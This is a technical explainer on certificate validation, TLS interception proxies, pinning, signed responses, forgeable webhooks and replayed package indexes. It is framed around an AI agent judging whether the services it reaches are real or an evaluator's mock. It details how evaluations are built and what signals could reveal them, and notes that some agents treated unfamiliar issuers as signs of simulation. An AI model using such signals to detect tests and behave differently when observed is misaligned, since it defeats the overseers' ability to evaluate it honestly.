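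A forged public chain is therefore a very unlikely explanation for a handshake accepted by a client that hasn't been tampered with. An evaluator who forged one would risk a public scandal, and possibly prosecution, when adding a private authority to the agent's trust store would achieve the same thing without those risks. If the agent has doubts, it should check whether the client has been altered.

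### A certificate covers a name, not a business

A handshake that passes every check shows only that the server is authorized to use a certain name. Suppose an evaluator invents a payment company called Northgate Pay, registers a suitable domain for a few euros, and requests a certificate. Let's Encrypt will issue one automatically, usually within minutes. When the evaluator runs a mock service on that domain, the name matches, the dates are valid, the signatures lead to a public root, the logs contain the certificate, and the server holds the key. Every check passes because the certificate is genuine, even though the company doesn't exist.

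Before issuing a domain-validated certificate, the authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. For an organisation-validated certificate, it also checks the identity of the organisation behind the domain. A client can tell the two apart by a code in the certificate, which the CA/Browser Forum has set as 2.23.140.1.2.1 for domain validation and 2.23.140.1.2.2 for organisation validation. The organisation-validation code is modest evidence that a legal entity exists, but the domain-validation code is no evidence against it, since many real businesses use the cheaper domain-validated certificates.

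The agent therefore needs some other reason to think that the name belongs to the company it has in mind. It may remember the company's domain from training. Companies replace their keys every few months but often keep a domain for decades, so a model is much more likely to remember a well-known payment company's domain correctly than its key. If the agent remembers the domain, and an honest client completes a handshake for exactly that domain, the evidence is strong. If the company is small or younger than the training data, the agent has no remembered domain to compare. A reviewer can search the logs for the date of the domain's first certificate, but a date of last week would fit both an invented company and a real one that had just opened.

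The organisation details can also make a working certificate look to an agent like an obvious test. One of Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 names its holder as "TEST D.D.", a fictional organisation in Zagreb, and the twelve certificates also cover names such as test12.hr and ssltest5, most of which nobody had registered. Fina had signed the certificates with its production keys, so any machine that trusted Fina would have accepted them for 1.1.1.1, a real and very busy internet address.

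### Why genuine chains look unfamiliar

A model may not recognise a genuine issuer whose name is newer than its training data. Some agents in 2026 took unfamiliar issuers for a sign that they were in a simulation, and Let's Encrypt's change of hierarchy that year shows how easily this can happen.

*Preview of Let's Encrypt's upcoming Root Ceremony* (Gable, July 2025) set out Let's Encrypt's plan for new roots, and *New "Generation Y" Hierarchy of Root and Intermediate Certificates* (Gable, November 2025) introduced two roots and six intermediates. The naming style also changed. The old main root gives its organisation as "Internet Security Research Group" and its name as "ISRG Root X1", whereas one of the new roots gives only "ISRG" and "Root YR".

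Existing machines do not trust a newly created root. In its list of authorities from August 2026, Let's Encrypt reported that the major trust stores had not yet included its new roots. It therefore uses cross-signing, in which an old root signs a certificate for the new root's key. The default chain for a site with an elliptic-curve key now runs from the site's certificate to YE1, then Root YE, then ISRG Root X2 and finally ISRG Root X1. This chain has three authorities between the site and the last root, rather than the one a model might predict, because the extra links let older machines accept it.

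Let's Encrypt had planned to move its default certificates to the new intermediates on 13 May 2026. On 8 May it found that the cross-signed certificates lacked a required field stating that they were for authenticating servers (Let's Encrypt, *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU*, 2026). It briefly stopped issuing certificates, then produced corrected cross-signatures. Meanwhile, it moved two optional certificate types that already used the new intermediates back to the old ones, and returned them to the new ones on 20 May. The default certificates moved to the new intermediates on 27 May. A site that renewed often during those weeks could have switched from a new issuer to an old one and back without anyone interfering.

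A genuine site can fail validation because of how it is configured. In *Heads up for anyone using Let's Encrypt with Caddy*, a forum thread about a web server program, an administrator describes certificate errors on a site whose settings asked for the smallest available chain. That chain ends at Root YE, which browsers don't yet trust. Removing the setting fixed the problem. An agent that visited the site before the fix would have seen an unknown root and a failed check, just as it would with a crude mock. A failed check leaves the agent without proof of the server's identity, so it shouldn't send a payment, but the failure doesn't show that the server is an imitation.

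In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of server certificates in steps. Apple proposed the change, and all four browser makers and 25 certificate authorities voted for it, with five authorities abstaining. The ballot's main argument is that a certificate describes the facts on the day it is issued and becomes less reliable over time. The Forum is also shortening how long an authority may rely on an earlier check of who controls the domain.

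| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Reuse of an earlier domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The limit in October 2026 is therefore 200 days, but it applies only to certificates issued since March. A 398-day certificate issued in early March 2026 complies and can remain valid until April 2027. Cloudflare's certificate from January 2025 lasted 385 days, which was normal then but would be too long for a new certificate now. A ten-year server certificate dated June 2026 almost certainly comes from a private authority, because the Forum's limits apply only to public ones. Many companies run private authorities for their internal systems, so even a ten-year certificate isn't a sign of a test.

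From 2029, a site that is always online will need at least eight certificates a year. Let's Encrypt's default certificates already last only 90 days, so nearly all those issued by the old intermediates had expired by October 2026. An agent that sees the unfamiliar issuer YR1 today is seeing what the genuine service would send. If it sees R12, which it may well remember from training, it is probably looking at an old recording or a machine whose clock is wrong.

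## Interception authorities and certificate pinning

The easiest way to get an imitation service past a client that checks certificates properly is to add a private certificate authority to the client's trust store. A proxy that holds this authority's key can issue itself a certificate for any website, decrypt the agent's traffic, and encrypt it again before sending it on. An authority used this way is called an interception authority.

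Interception authorities have ordinary uses. Companies use them to inspect employees' connections for malware and leaked data, antivirus programs use them on home computers, and so do some sandboxes where coding agents do real work. Finding one is good evidence that something between the agent and the service can read and change the traffic. It doesn't show that the session is a test, or that a refund sent through the proxy will have no effect.

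### How interception works

The free program mitmproxy intercepts web traffic. According to its documentation page *About Certificates*, it creates its own certificate authority the first time it runs, with a key that differs on every installation. The user then adds the authority's root certificate to the trust store, which takes one command on Windows.

Suppose the evaluator has done this in the agent's sandbox and configured the sandbox to use the proxy. The agent is about to send a 40-euro refund request to the payment company at pay.example.

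1. The agent's client connects to the proxy and sends "CONNECT pay.example:443", a request to open a channel to that server.
2. The proxy replies that the channel is open, although it hasn't contacted the server yet.
3. The client begins a TLS handshake. Its first message contains the name pay.example.
4. The proxy pauses this handshake, connects to the real pay.example, and completes a separate handshake there.
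5. The proxy copies the names and the organisation from the payment company's certificate into a new certificate, which contains a key that the proxy holds. It signs this certificate with the interception authority's key.
6. The proxy sends the new certificate to the client and finishes the paused handshake. The client finds the right name, valid dates and a signature from an authority in its trust store, so it accepts the connection.
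7. The client sends the refund request. The proxy decrypts it, encrypts it again and passes it to the payment company, and the answer returns the same way.

Both handshakes are valid. The proxy signs its handshake with the agent using the private key for the certificate it made, and the payment company signs its handshake with the proxy. The request is plain text inside the proxy, so the proxy can read it, change 40 euros to 400, or answer it without contacting the payment company.

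Only the proxy, not the agent's client, can now check the payment company's identity, and some proxies do it badly. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues tested twelve corporate interception devices for *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (2017). One did not check certificates at all, and another's check was broken. Behind either device, the agent would see a valid certificate even if the device had connected to an impostor.

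The evaluator doesn't have to configure the client to use the proxy. In what mitmproxy calls transparent mode, a firewall redirects the agent's connections to the proxy, so the client sends no CONNECT request and the agent won't find a proxy setting.

### A proxy that only forwards

A conventional proxy opens the channel the client requests and copies the encrypted bytes in both directions. It needs no certificate authority, because the agent's client performs the handshake with the payment company. *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, by Fisher and Valenta, calls this a non-terminating proxy, and calls a proxy terminating if the client's TLS connection ends there.

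A forwarding proxy usually has the server's name. It can measure how much data passes and when, and it can delay or cut the connection, but it can't read or alter the refund. To get around regional blocks, *Explicit QUIC Proxies for Server-Side Geo-blocking Bypass* (2026) puts an intercepting proxy on the user's own machine, because a proxy in the network can't detect whether the server accepted a request.

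The same limit affects rules about what an agent may do. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a "limited" mode in OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which allows requests that read data and blocks those that change it. HTTPS encrypts the request type, so the proxy can't apply this rule to an HTTPS connection unless it decrypts the traffic. The software can optionally intercept these connections, using a certificate authority it generates itself. A company that wants its agent to look up payments but never refund them has the same reason to intercept as an evaluator.

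### One refund in three set-ups

Suppose the payment company has an elliptic-curve certificate from Let's Encrypt, so its chain follows the current default described earlier. The agent sends the same refund request over a direct connection, through a forwarding proxy, and through mitmproxy with its default settings.

| | Direct connection | Forwarding proxy | Interception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, from the site to the trusted root | pay.example, YE1, Root YE, ISRG Root X2, ISRG Root X1 | pay.example, YE1, Root YE, ISRG Root X2, ISRG Root X1 | pay.example, mitmproxy |
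| Key that signs the agent's handshake | The payment company's | The payment company's | The proxy's |
| Transparency timestamps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proxy can read or change the amount | No proxy | No | Yes |
| The refund may be real | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chain is the same in the first two columns, so the agent can't use certificates to tell a forwarding proxy from a direct connection. It may find a proxy address in the sandbox's settings, but a firewall can redirect traffic to a forwarding proxy even when the settings don't list an address.

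The third column is easy to recognise only because mitmproxy puts its own name on its authority. The evaluator can supply a different authority and give it any name, including "ISRG Root X1". A client would normally reject this false root, because its key isn't the one in the trust store. Once the evaluator has installed it, the client accepts it, and a printed chain can show all the names in the first column. The certificates' fingerprints would still differ from the real ones.

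mitmproxy also has an option, off by default, that appends the real server's certificates to the chain as extras. An agent that searches the output for "Let's Encrypt" will then find a real Let's Encrypt certificate that played no part in the check. The certificate that matters is the first one, since the server must hold its key, together with the path from it to a trusted root.

### Signs of interception and their limits

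An unfamiliar certificate issuer is the obvious sign of interception, but the name can also belong to a new public authority, as YR1 does. The length of the chain doesn't help much. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* that, on a university network, over 80% of chains from intercepted connections had three certificates, while over 60% of chains from public authorities had two. Three-certificate chains are therefore common under interception but not rare elsewhere, and Let's Encrypt's extra links have since made some public chains longer.

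Missing transparency timestamps are better evidence of interception. The proxy can't get valid timestamps for a certificate signed by a private authority, and the real certificate's timestamps aren't valid for the new one. APNIC's *Investigating hidden root certificates in the wild* (2022) notes that locally added roots fall outside Certificate Transparency. A certificate without timestamps suggests interception on a payment company's public website, but it is normal on a company's internal server.

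Dong and colleagues used the public logs to separate these cases. For each certificate whose issuer was missing from the major trust stores, they looked up the same domain in the logs. If the logs showed a different issuer for the same period, they suspected interception and investigated the issuer by hand. An agent could try the same comparison, but its search of the logs, unlike a reviewer's, would pass through the same proxy, which could alter the results.

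The agent can also compare its trust store with Mozilla's published list. An extra root means that interception is possible, but not that it happened on a particular connection, since an administrator may have added the root for an internal website. Finding no extra root doesn't rule out interception either, because different programs on one machine can use different trust stores.

An agent can learn little about its connection to one website by checking its connection to another. According to mitmproxy's *Ignoring Domains*, a user can list hosts that the proxy should pass through unmodified, or use another option to intercept only chosen hosts. A sandbox might leave software downloads alone and intercept payments. Even if an agent sees the genuine certificate chain for a download site, it has to check the connection to the payment company to find out whether its refunds are being intercepted.

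An agent with clear evidence of interception still doesn't know what is at the other end of the connection. mitmproxy's *Introduction* lists passing traffic to a server, changing it with scripts, and replaying recorded responses as features of the same program. The agent sees the same certificate in each case. By default, the proxy contacts the real server to copy its certificate, but the evaluator can turn this off, or leave it on and still answer the refund request with a recorded response. Unless the agent has other evidence that the request won't reach the payment company, it should assume that the refund will move money.

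### How common interception is

Durumeric and colleagues made the best-known measurement of interception on the internet. They worked from the servers' side, where the proxy's certificate isn't visible, and looked for a mismatch between two things a browser sends: the User-Agent header in the encrypted request, which names the browser, and the first TLS message, which lists the algorithms and extensions the browser supports. The choice and order of the items in that list depend on the software. If the header names Chrome but the list includes something Chrome has never supported, another program probably made the connection.

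They recorded the lists that four major browsers and many interception products send, then compared them with 7.75 billion handshakes.

| Source of the handshakes | Period | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% |
| Popular online shops | August and September 2015 | 6.2% |
| Cloudflare, US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% |

From these figures, Durumeric and colleagues estimated that proxies intercepted 5–10% of all HTTPS connections. The Cloudflare figure needed the most cleaning. It was initially 31%, probably because many bots give a false browser name, so they kept only large American networks that mainly serve ordinary users. The method also undercounts interception because it misses proxies that copy the browser's list exactly.

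Most of this interception came from ordinary security software. Among the shop connections that could be matched to a particular product, 58% went through antivirus programs and 35% through corporate proxies. Malware accounted for only 1% of the intercepted traffic. Firefox's rate was probably lower because it has its own trust store, so a program that adds its certificate authority only to the operating system's store can't intercept Firefox's connections. Separate trust stores also cause confusing errors in agents' sandboxes.

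These numbers are ten years old. Fisher and Valenta repeated the Cloudflare measurement in March 2019 and got 18.6%, counting only connections with a recognisable browser name. A calculation closer to the earlier study's gave 11.3%, so little had changed. Dong and colleagues counted 42.75 million intercepted connections on their university network between September 2020 and August 2021, from 80 interception issuers. Security and networking companies such as Zscaler and Fortinet accounted for 95% of these connections. Dong and colleagues don't report what share of all traffic was intercepted, so their count can't be compared directly with the earlier rates.

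No comparable worldwide measurement seems to have appeared since 2019, and *Explicit QUIC Proxies* still cites Durumeric and colleagues for the prevalence of interception. These studies mostly measured people's browsers, but for an agent, the practices of the companies that run agents matter more.

### Interception around working agents

Since April 2026, Cloudflare has offered interception in the sandboxes it sells for running agents and other untrusted code. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (Cloudflare, 2026) announces it along with rules on which sites a sandbox may reach and a feature called credential injection, which keeps a secret such as the payment company's access key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy adds the key before forwarding the request. The key belongs inside the encrypted request, so the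 proxy has to decrypt the request to insert it.

In this arrangement, the proxy holds a working payment key and the refund goes through. But an agent could easily conclude that the refund can't be real, because it finds a private issuer on the payment company's certificate and no valid payment key in its sandbox.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, seems to work behind a similar proxy when it runs in the cloud. *The Upstream Proxy*, an outside analysis by oldeucryptoboi, describes a gateway that ends the TLS connection and presents its own certificate. At startup, Claude Code downloads the gateway's certificate authority and merges it with the sandbox's existing list of authorities. If the download fails, it continues without the proxy. On this account, Claude Code could receive certificates from a private issuer in one session and a public issuer in the next, even if neither session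 is a test.

On a user's own computer, Claude Code can connect directly to websites. In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna ran his copy behind an intercepting proxy to see what it sent. When it fetched example.com, the request went straight to that site with a header identifying it as Claude, and the real site returned its usual page even though McCanna was intercepting the traffic.

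Company networks also intercept traffic. Anthropic tells customers that inspection proxies work with Claude Code once the company's root certificate is in the operating system's trust store. This depends on the version of Node.js, which runs Claude Code, because older versions read only a built-in list of authorities and any others the user names in a setting. That may explain a problem described in *Fixing TLS Inspection Issues for Claude Code*, a support page from the network security company Cato Networks. Claude Code may reject Cato's certificate even though the operating system trusts it, and report a self-signed certificate in the chain.

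An agent can meet this error mid-task. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a thread on Docker's user forum, a coding agent's documentation search fails with the same error while its web search works. The user attributes the failure to the proxy that controls outgoing traffic and asks how to make the containers trust its certificate. The two tools probably use different trust stores or routes, though to the agent the mismatch could look like a sign of a badly built simulation.

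According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, all outbound traffic from Codex's cloud environments also passes through a proxy, for security and to prevent abuse. That description fits either a forwarding proxy or an intercepting one. In the forum thread *Codex internet access not working*, users report that direct connections fail with an error meaning "network unreachable", and one reply recommends using the proxy setting. An agent that tries only direct connections might think it is in a sealed test environment.

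Interception is therefore weak evidence of a test. An evaluator can also run a test inside one of these production sandboxes, where the agent would see the same certificate authority as in ordinary work. How much a failed check should change the agent's estimate that it is being tested depends on how often the check fails in tests and in ordinary work, a calculation covered later.

### What pinning checks

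An interception authority works because the client accepts certificates from any authority in its trust store. With pinning, the client accepts only a key or certificate fixed in advance, regardless of which authorities are in the trust store.

Developers often pin a hash of the public key instead of the whole certificate, so that the pin still matches when the site renews its certificate with the same key. The client usually starts with ordinary chain validation. It then hashes the public key in each certificate on the accepted path and checks that at least one hash matches a stored value. In the refund example, a client that has pinned YE1's key finds a match in the first two set-ups. Under interception, the path contains only the proxy's key and the interception authority's key. Neither matches, so the client closes the connection before it sends the refund. It does so even if the interception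 authority is named "YE1", because it compares keys rather than names.

Pinning the server's own key is the strictest option, but the client stops working when the site changes that key, and many sites do so each time they renew their certificate. A root authority's key may last for more than a decade, but a client that pins it accepts any certificate for the right name that chains to that root. Pinning a root is usually enough to catch an interception proxy, because the proxy can't get its certificate signed by the public authority.

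### Why browsers gave up HTTP Public Key Pinning

Browsers once let any website set its own pins. HTTP Public Key Pinning, standardised in 2015 as RFC 7469, used a response header containing key hashes and a duration in seconds. A browser that received the header over a valid connection remembered the hashes and refused other keys for that site until the duration ended. The site had to list at least one backup key outside the current certificate chain, in case it lost the main one.

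This made mistakes very damaging. Suppose the payment company set pins for 60 days, then lost both its main key and its backup. Returning customers' browsers would refuse to connect for up to 60 days, and a new certificate wouldn't help. Someone who briefly took over the site could cause the same damage on purpose by sending pins for keys that only they held. Few sites used the feature, and Certificate Transparency offered a safer way to discover wrongly issued certificates. Chrome removed the pinning feature in January 2019 and Firefox a year later.

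HTTP Public Key Pinning would have given an agent little protection. A browser learned a site's pins only from a header sent on an earlier visit or from a list built into the browser. An agent in a fresh container has made no earlier visit, and its first would go through the evaluator's proxy, which could delete the header.

Even at its height, this kind of pinning didn't stop interception with a locally installed authority. Durumeric and colleagues noted that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pin check if the certificate chain ended in a root that an administrator had added, rather than one supplied with the browser or operating system. Internet Explorer and Edge didn't support pinning.

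The exception for locally added roots makes sense because anyone who can add a root to a computer can usually replace the browser too. Enforcing the pin wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would stop many antivirus programs and company proxies from working. Browser pins were meant to catch a public authority that issues a certificate to the wrong person. Browsers shipped with DigiNotar as an authority, so the exception didn't apply and Chrome's built-in pins exposed the false DigiNotar certificate. An agent that controls a browser shouldn't treat a successful connection to a pinned site as evidence against interception.

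### When a pin defeats interception

Other programs can enforce their pins without this exception. The mitmproxy documentation lists the Twitter app, Windows Update and Apple's App Store as software that fails when the proxy intercepts its traffic. An evaluator can let these connections through without decrypting them or modify the program. For phone apps, the documentation lists several tools that remove or bypass the pinning check, one of which does so automatically.

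Many apps don't pin certificates. In *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, the apps accepted the proxy's certificate on every intercepted connection, across 336 servers. A successful connection from an ordinary app is therefore weak evidence that nobody is reading its traffic. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, left missing pins out of its main vulnerability results because an attacker would first have to install a root certificate on the victim's device. That exclusion makes sense for phones, where installing a root is difficult, but an evaluator can install one in an agent's sandbox in seconds.

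A pin defeats interception if the client enforces it without exception and the evaluator can't alter the client or its stored keys. A client on a reviewer's own computer can meet both conditions. So can a refund tool that an outside company runs on its own servers, with the payment company's key built in. If the evaluator's proxy sits between that tool and the payment company, the tool refuses to connect. But the agent receives the tool's answer through the harness, where the pin doesn't protect it.

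The evaluator can replace the program or change the pin inside the sandbox. Pinning may still help an agent, particularly if whoever set up the proxy did so for routine reasons and didn't try to hide it. The command-line program curl has an option, --pinnedpubkey, that compares the server's key with a given hash and stops before sending the request if they differ. This check applies even when the server's certificate was issued under a locally installed root.

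Getting the right hash is difficult. If the agent downloads it through the same proxy, the proxy can supply the hash of its own key. A hash in the user's instructions is only as reliable as the harness that delivers it. A server key remembered from training is probably out of date, but the agent could compare the fingerprint of the last certificate in the accepted path with that of a root it remembers, such as ISRG Root X1. This requires a program that prints the path it accepted, because curl's pinning option checks only the server's key.

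If the pin matches and the client reports the check accurately, no proxy on that connection is using an added certificate authority to decrypt the traffic. A proxy that only forwards traffic may still be present, because it passes on the payment company's real key unchanged. If the pin doesn't match, the cause could be interception, a routine key change, or an imitation of the service. The agent should then hold the refund and ask the user, because it can't tell who would receive the request.

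## Signed responses and signed records

An intercepting proxy can alter a refund confirmation because the agent's TLS connection ends at the proxy. If the payment company also signs the confirmation itself, the signature travels with the data. The proxy can still read the confirmation, but it can't change 40 euros to 400 without invalidating the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard published as RFC 9421, lists TLS inspection as one reason to sign web messages this way.

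### How a server signs a response

The standard lets a server sign chosen parts of its response, along with parts of the request that led to it. For the refund at pay.example, it could work like this:

1. The server hashes the body of the confirmation and puts the hash in a header called Content-Digest.
2. It writes out the parts it wants to cover, one per line: the status code, the Content-Digest, the method and path of the agent's request, and the request's own Content-Digest.
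3. It adds a last line that lists those parts, the time, an identifier for its key and, if the agent sent one, a nonce.
4. It signs the whole text with its private key and sends the signature and the last line as two more headers.
5. The client rebuilds the same text from the request it sent and the response it received, and checks the signature. It then hashes the body and compares the result with the Content-Digest.

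A careless client can easily skip the second half of step 5. The signature covers the hash in the header, not the body, so a client that never checks the body against that hash will accept any body. A proxy can also change anything the server left off its list of signed components without invalidating the signature. In one example from Backman and colleagues, the server leaves out the query string because it is irrelevant to the response.

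If a response's signature also covers the request, an agent behind a proxy can detect changes to what it sent. Suppose the proxy changes the outgoing request from 40 euros to 400 and updates the request's hash to match. The payment company refunds 400 euros and signs a response that covers the altered hash. The client rebuilds the signed text from its own 40-euro request, so the signature check fails. The agent discovers the change, but only after the money has gone. This works only if the client included a Content-Digest in its request, since otherwise the server can't cover the request's body.

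The agent can use the Accept-Signature header to request a signature and supply a nonce. The server may ignore the request, and a proxy can remove the signature and still leave a valid response. A missing signature is therefore suspicious only if the agent knows that the service always signs. The agent also needs the company's public key from a source that the evaluator doesn't control, because an evaluator can sign a mock service's response with their own key.

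### What services sign in practice

Few web services sign their responses with this standard. It is more commonly used to sign requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, signs its requests so that websites can recognise it.

Responses from language models usually have no signature either. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes adding one that covers the request, the response and a nonce from the client. The client can mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide it should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Guan has built a prototype and tested it locally. To show the practical need for something like this, Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services reselling or imitating access to well-known models, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Almost 46% of the endpoints it tested failed a check of which model was answering. Guan notes that the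 signature would show only that the signer vouches for this answer to this request, not which model weights produced it.

JSON Web Signatures are widely used. Each has a payload, a header that names the signing algorithm, and a signature that covers both. Services such as "Sign in with Google" use them for login tokens, which contain an expiry time and can contain the client's nonce. A login token with the right nonce is good evidence that Google is answering now, but it doesn't show that another service, such as a payment service, is genuine. Apple uses the same format for App Store purchase records, which include a field showing whether the purchase was real or made in Apple's test environment.

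The algorithm named in the header can be a public-key signature or a shared-secret code, and a client that relies on the header to choose between them is easy to fool. Backman and colleagues describe an attack on a client that is meant to check RSA signatures and has the company's public RSA key. The attacker sends a message that names a shared-secret algorithm instead, and the client uses the public key as the secret. Anyone can get the public key, so anyone can produce a code that passes. To prevent this, the client has to fix the algorithm in advance.

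DNSSEC records and software package indexes are also widely used, but they aren't signed separately for each request. The operator signs a record once, and everybody receives the same copy. With DNSSEC, the operator of pay.example signs the record that gives the site's address, and a chain of signatures links that record to the root key. Each signature has a start date and an end date, often a few weeks apart. A proxy can't forge the address, but the signature doesn't cover what the server at that address sends. Many domains, including most under .com, have no DNSSEC signatures.

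An agent's tools may also carry signatures. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a signature scheme for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The server signs a hash of each tool's definition together with its version, a timestamp and a hash of the software it depends on, and the client checks these before every call. The client would detect a change to the refund tool's description since the user approved it, but not a made-up refund number, because the signature doesn't cover the tool's results.

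### A webhook the evaluator can forge

A webhook is a message that a service sends to a customer's server when something happens, such as a refund going through. Many webhooks carry an authentication code made with a shared secret. This code is often called a signature, but anyone who can check it can also produce one.

Stripe, a large payment company, documents its scheme in detail. The account owner registers a web address for receiving messages, and Stripe creates a secret for it that begins with "whsec_". The owner can display the secret by clicking a button. Each message then arrives with a header that contains a time and a code. In Stripe's example the time is 1492774577, counted in seconds from the start of 1970, which is 11:36:17 UTC on 21 April 2017. To check a message, the receiver

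1. joins the time, a full stop and the body of the message, exactly as received;
2. computes a code from this text and the secret, using a standard construction called HMAC with SHA-256;
3. compares the result with the code in the header;
4. compares the time in the header with the machine's clock. Stripe's libraries allow a difference of five minutes by default.

Suppose the evaluator opened the Stripe account. They write a message reporting a successful refund of 40 euros, put the current time in front of it, compute the code with the secret from their account page, and send the result to the agent's server. Steps 3 and 4 both pass, though Stripe was not involved. This takes only a few lines of code. The tests for Stripe's Python library generate headers from a dummy secret and confirm that the library accepts them.

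The code still stops strangers from sending false payment notices to a shop, as Stripe designed it to. In a test, though, the evaluator usually has the secret, so a valid code is almost no evidence that the service is genuine.

The time in the header limits replay, because changing it would invalidate the code. But developers can turn this protection off, sometimes by accident. Stripe warns that a tolerance of 0 disables the age check, though a developer might expect it to be the strictest setting. In a code sample from Ripple, another payments company, a maximum age of 0 does the same. A test in Debian's copy of the Stripe library sets no tolerance, and a message with the timestamp 12345, which is early on 1 January 1970, passes.

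Stripe's servers also send test events on request. These carry an additional fake code, labelled "v0", while the only valid code for live events is "v1". A "v0" code therefore suggests a test event, but an evaluator who forges a message can leave it out.

Some companies, including PayPal, sign webhooks with a private key instead. An evaluator with a PayPal account can verify the messages but can't sign new ones. They can still save genuine messages and resend them.

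### Replaying a package index

Replay works well even against a sound public-key signature, as software package indexes show. Debian signs an index file that contains hashes of its package lists, and those lists contain the hash of every package. One signature thus protects the entire archive, whether the files come from a volunteer's mirror, through an intercepting proxy, or from a disk in the evaluator's office. An agent that installs a package and sees every signature verify has learned that Debian published the package, but not that its sandbox is connected to the internet.

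Some of Debian's indexes contain an expiry date, typically a week after publication. Suppose an evaluator copied one on 1 September 2026 that expires on 8 September, and the agent downloads the copy on 7 October. If the clock is correct, the package manager rejects the index because it has expired. If the evaluator has set the clock to 5 September, the package manager accepts the index, and every signature is genuine. The index for Debian's main stable release has usually had no expiry date, so the package manager accepts an old copy of it without any change to the clock.

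If an evaluator sets a sandbox's clock back, the sandbox can no longer use Debian's live archive, because Debian's package manager rejects indexes dated in the future. An agent that sees a "not valid yet" error on a package index should suspect the clock before the archive.

The Update Framework (TUF), a design for software updates, addresses two attacks that use stale data. In a rollback attack, an attacker gives the client an older version than one it has already seen. In an indefinite freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same old files, so the client never learns about new ones. An attacker who controls the connection can always block updates, and TUF's goal in that case is "not allowing an inability to update to go unnoticed".

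The Update Framework (TUF) divides the work among several signed files. A root file lists the keys for all the others. A small timestamp file, which the repository re-signs frequently, identifies the current snapshot file. The snapshot gives the version numbers of the package lists, which contain the packages' hashes. According to an early TUF description of the client, it fetches the timestamp file first, checks it with the key in its stored copy of the root file, and only then downloads the rest. The client prevents rollback attacks by rejecting any file with a lower version number than the last one it received. It also rejects expired files, which exposes freeze attacks.

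A server has to sign the timestamp file automatically, so the timestamp key is easier to steal than a key kept offline. The Update Framework therefore forbids using such online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. A thief with only the timestamp key could make an old index look current but couldn't add a malicious package to it.

The client's version and expiry checks are little help to an agent in the evaluator's sandbox. The version check depends on records of earlier updates, and a fresh container has only the records the evaluator put in its image. The expiry check depends on the right time, because a TUF client notes the time when an update starts and compares every expiry date with it. In Mamba, a package installer, this reference time is an ordinary variable that the program can set to the present or any other time. So an evaluator can record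 a complete set of TUF files and replay them to a new container with its clock set to the day of the recording.

Clocks can also be wrong without anyone tampering with them. *RFC-0134* (2021) describes how devices running Fuchsia, a Google operating system, start with a fixed time that may be several months old and check for updates without waiting for the correct time. On such a clock, metadata that expired last month would look current. Fuchsia's developers decided to stop making updates depend on a synchronised clock.

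A genuine repository can fail an expiry check too. Attila-SWE (2025) opened a problem report with Joomla, a program for building websites. In June 2026, another user wrote there that an update had stopped because the timestamp file had expired that morning. The project may have been late in signing a new file, or a cache may have given the user an old copy. An agent that gets this error can tell that its data is stale, but not whether someone caused this deliberately.

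A fresh, correctly signed package can still do harm. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that TUF and similar systems authenticate who published software and how they built it, but that the software can contain hidden code.

### TLSNotary and proofs of what a server sent

Most services don't sign their responses, and a saved TLS session doesn't prove to a third party what the server sent, because whoever ran the client could have forged a message such as a refund confirmation. TLSNotary and related protocols solve this problem without any change to the server. The client shares its side of the connection with a second party, called the notary, so the client can't forge the server's messages alone.

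In the toy key exchange described earlier, the client and the payment company agreed on the secret 14. With a notary, the client's share of that secret might be 9 and the notary's 5. The two use secure two-party computation to encrypt the request and process the reply without seeing each other's shares, and the notary doesn't see the contents. After the payment company has answered, the client commits to the transcript by sending the notary a value that fixes the transcript without revealing it. The client can learn the notary's share only after this commitment, when it is too late to invent a different reply. The notary signs the commitment. The client can later show a reviewer the refund's amount and status while keeping the account's access key hidden.

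*TrustedARI* (2026) calls this notary mode and distinguishes it from proxy mode, in which the second party relays the encrypted traffic between client and server and keeps a copy. The client then proves that the copy decrypts to a certain text. Proxy mode is usually faster, but the second party has to be sure it is connected to the real server.

The proof convinces anyone who trusts the notary not to conspire with the client. If the evaluator runs both, they can put 9 and 5 together and write whatever reply they like. A reviewer should therefore run the notary or choose one who is independent of the evaluator. The reviewer also has to check the payment company's certificate against their own trust store, which won't include an interception authority that the evaluator added to the sandbox. The agent gains less from the proof, since it would have to verify it on the evaluator's machine or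 rely on the result the harness reports.

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) apply these proofs to agents. The host, the party that runs an agent's machine, could alter the agent's inputs or publish its own decisions under the agent's name. An evaluator is in the same position during a test. To guard against this, the agent's calls to outside services produce proofs that a third party can check. For calls that involve a secret, such as an access key, the paper recommends notarised TLS transcripts, with which a call typically took less than three times as long as a direct one. For public data such as prices, it uses a proxy with less overhead, which runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can attest which program it is running. Grigor and colleagues combined the two methods in a trading agent that produces a proof for each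 decision.

The guarantees of signed responses and signed records depend on the outside services being honest and not cooperating with the host. The host can still delay results, suppress them, or choose which to show. For example, an evaluator could run a refund task five times and give the reviewer only the proofs from the one run that went well.

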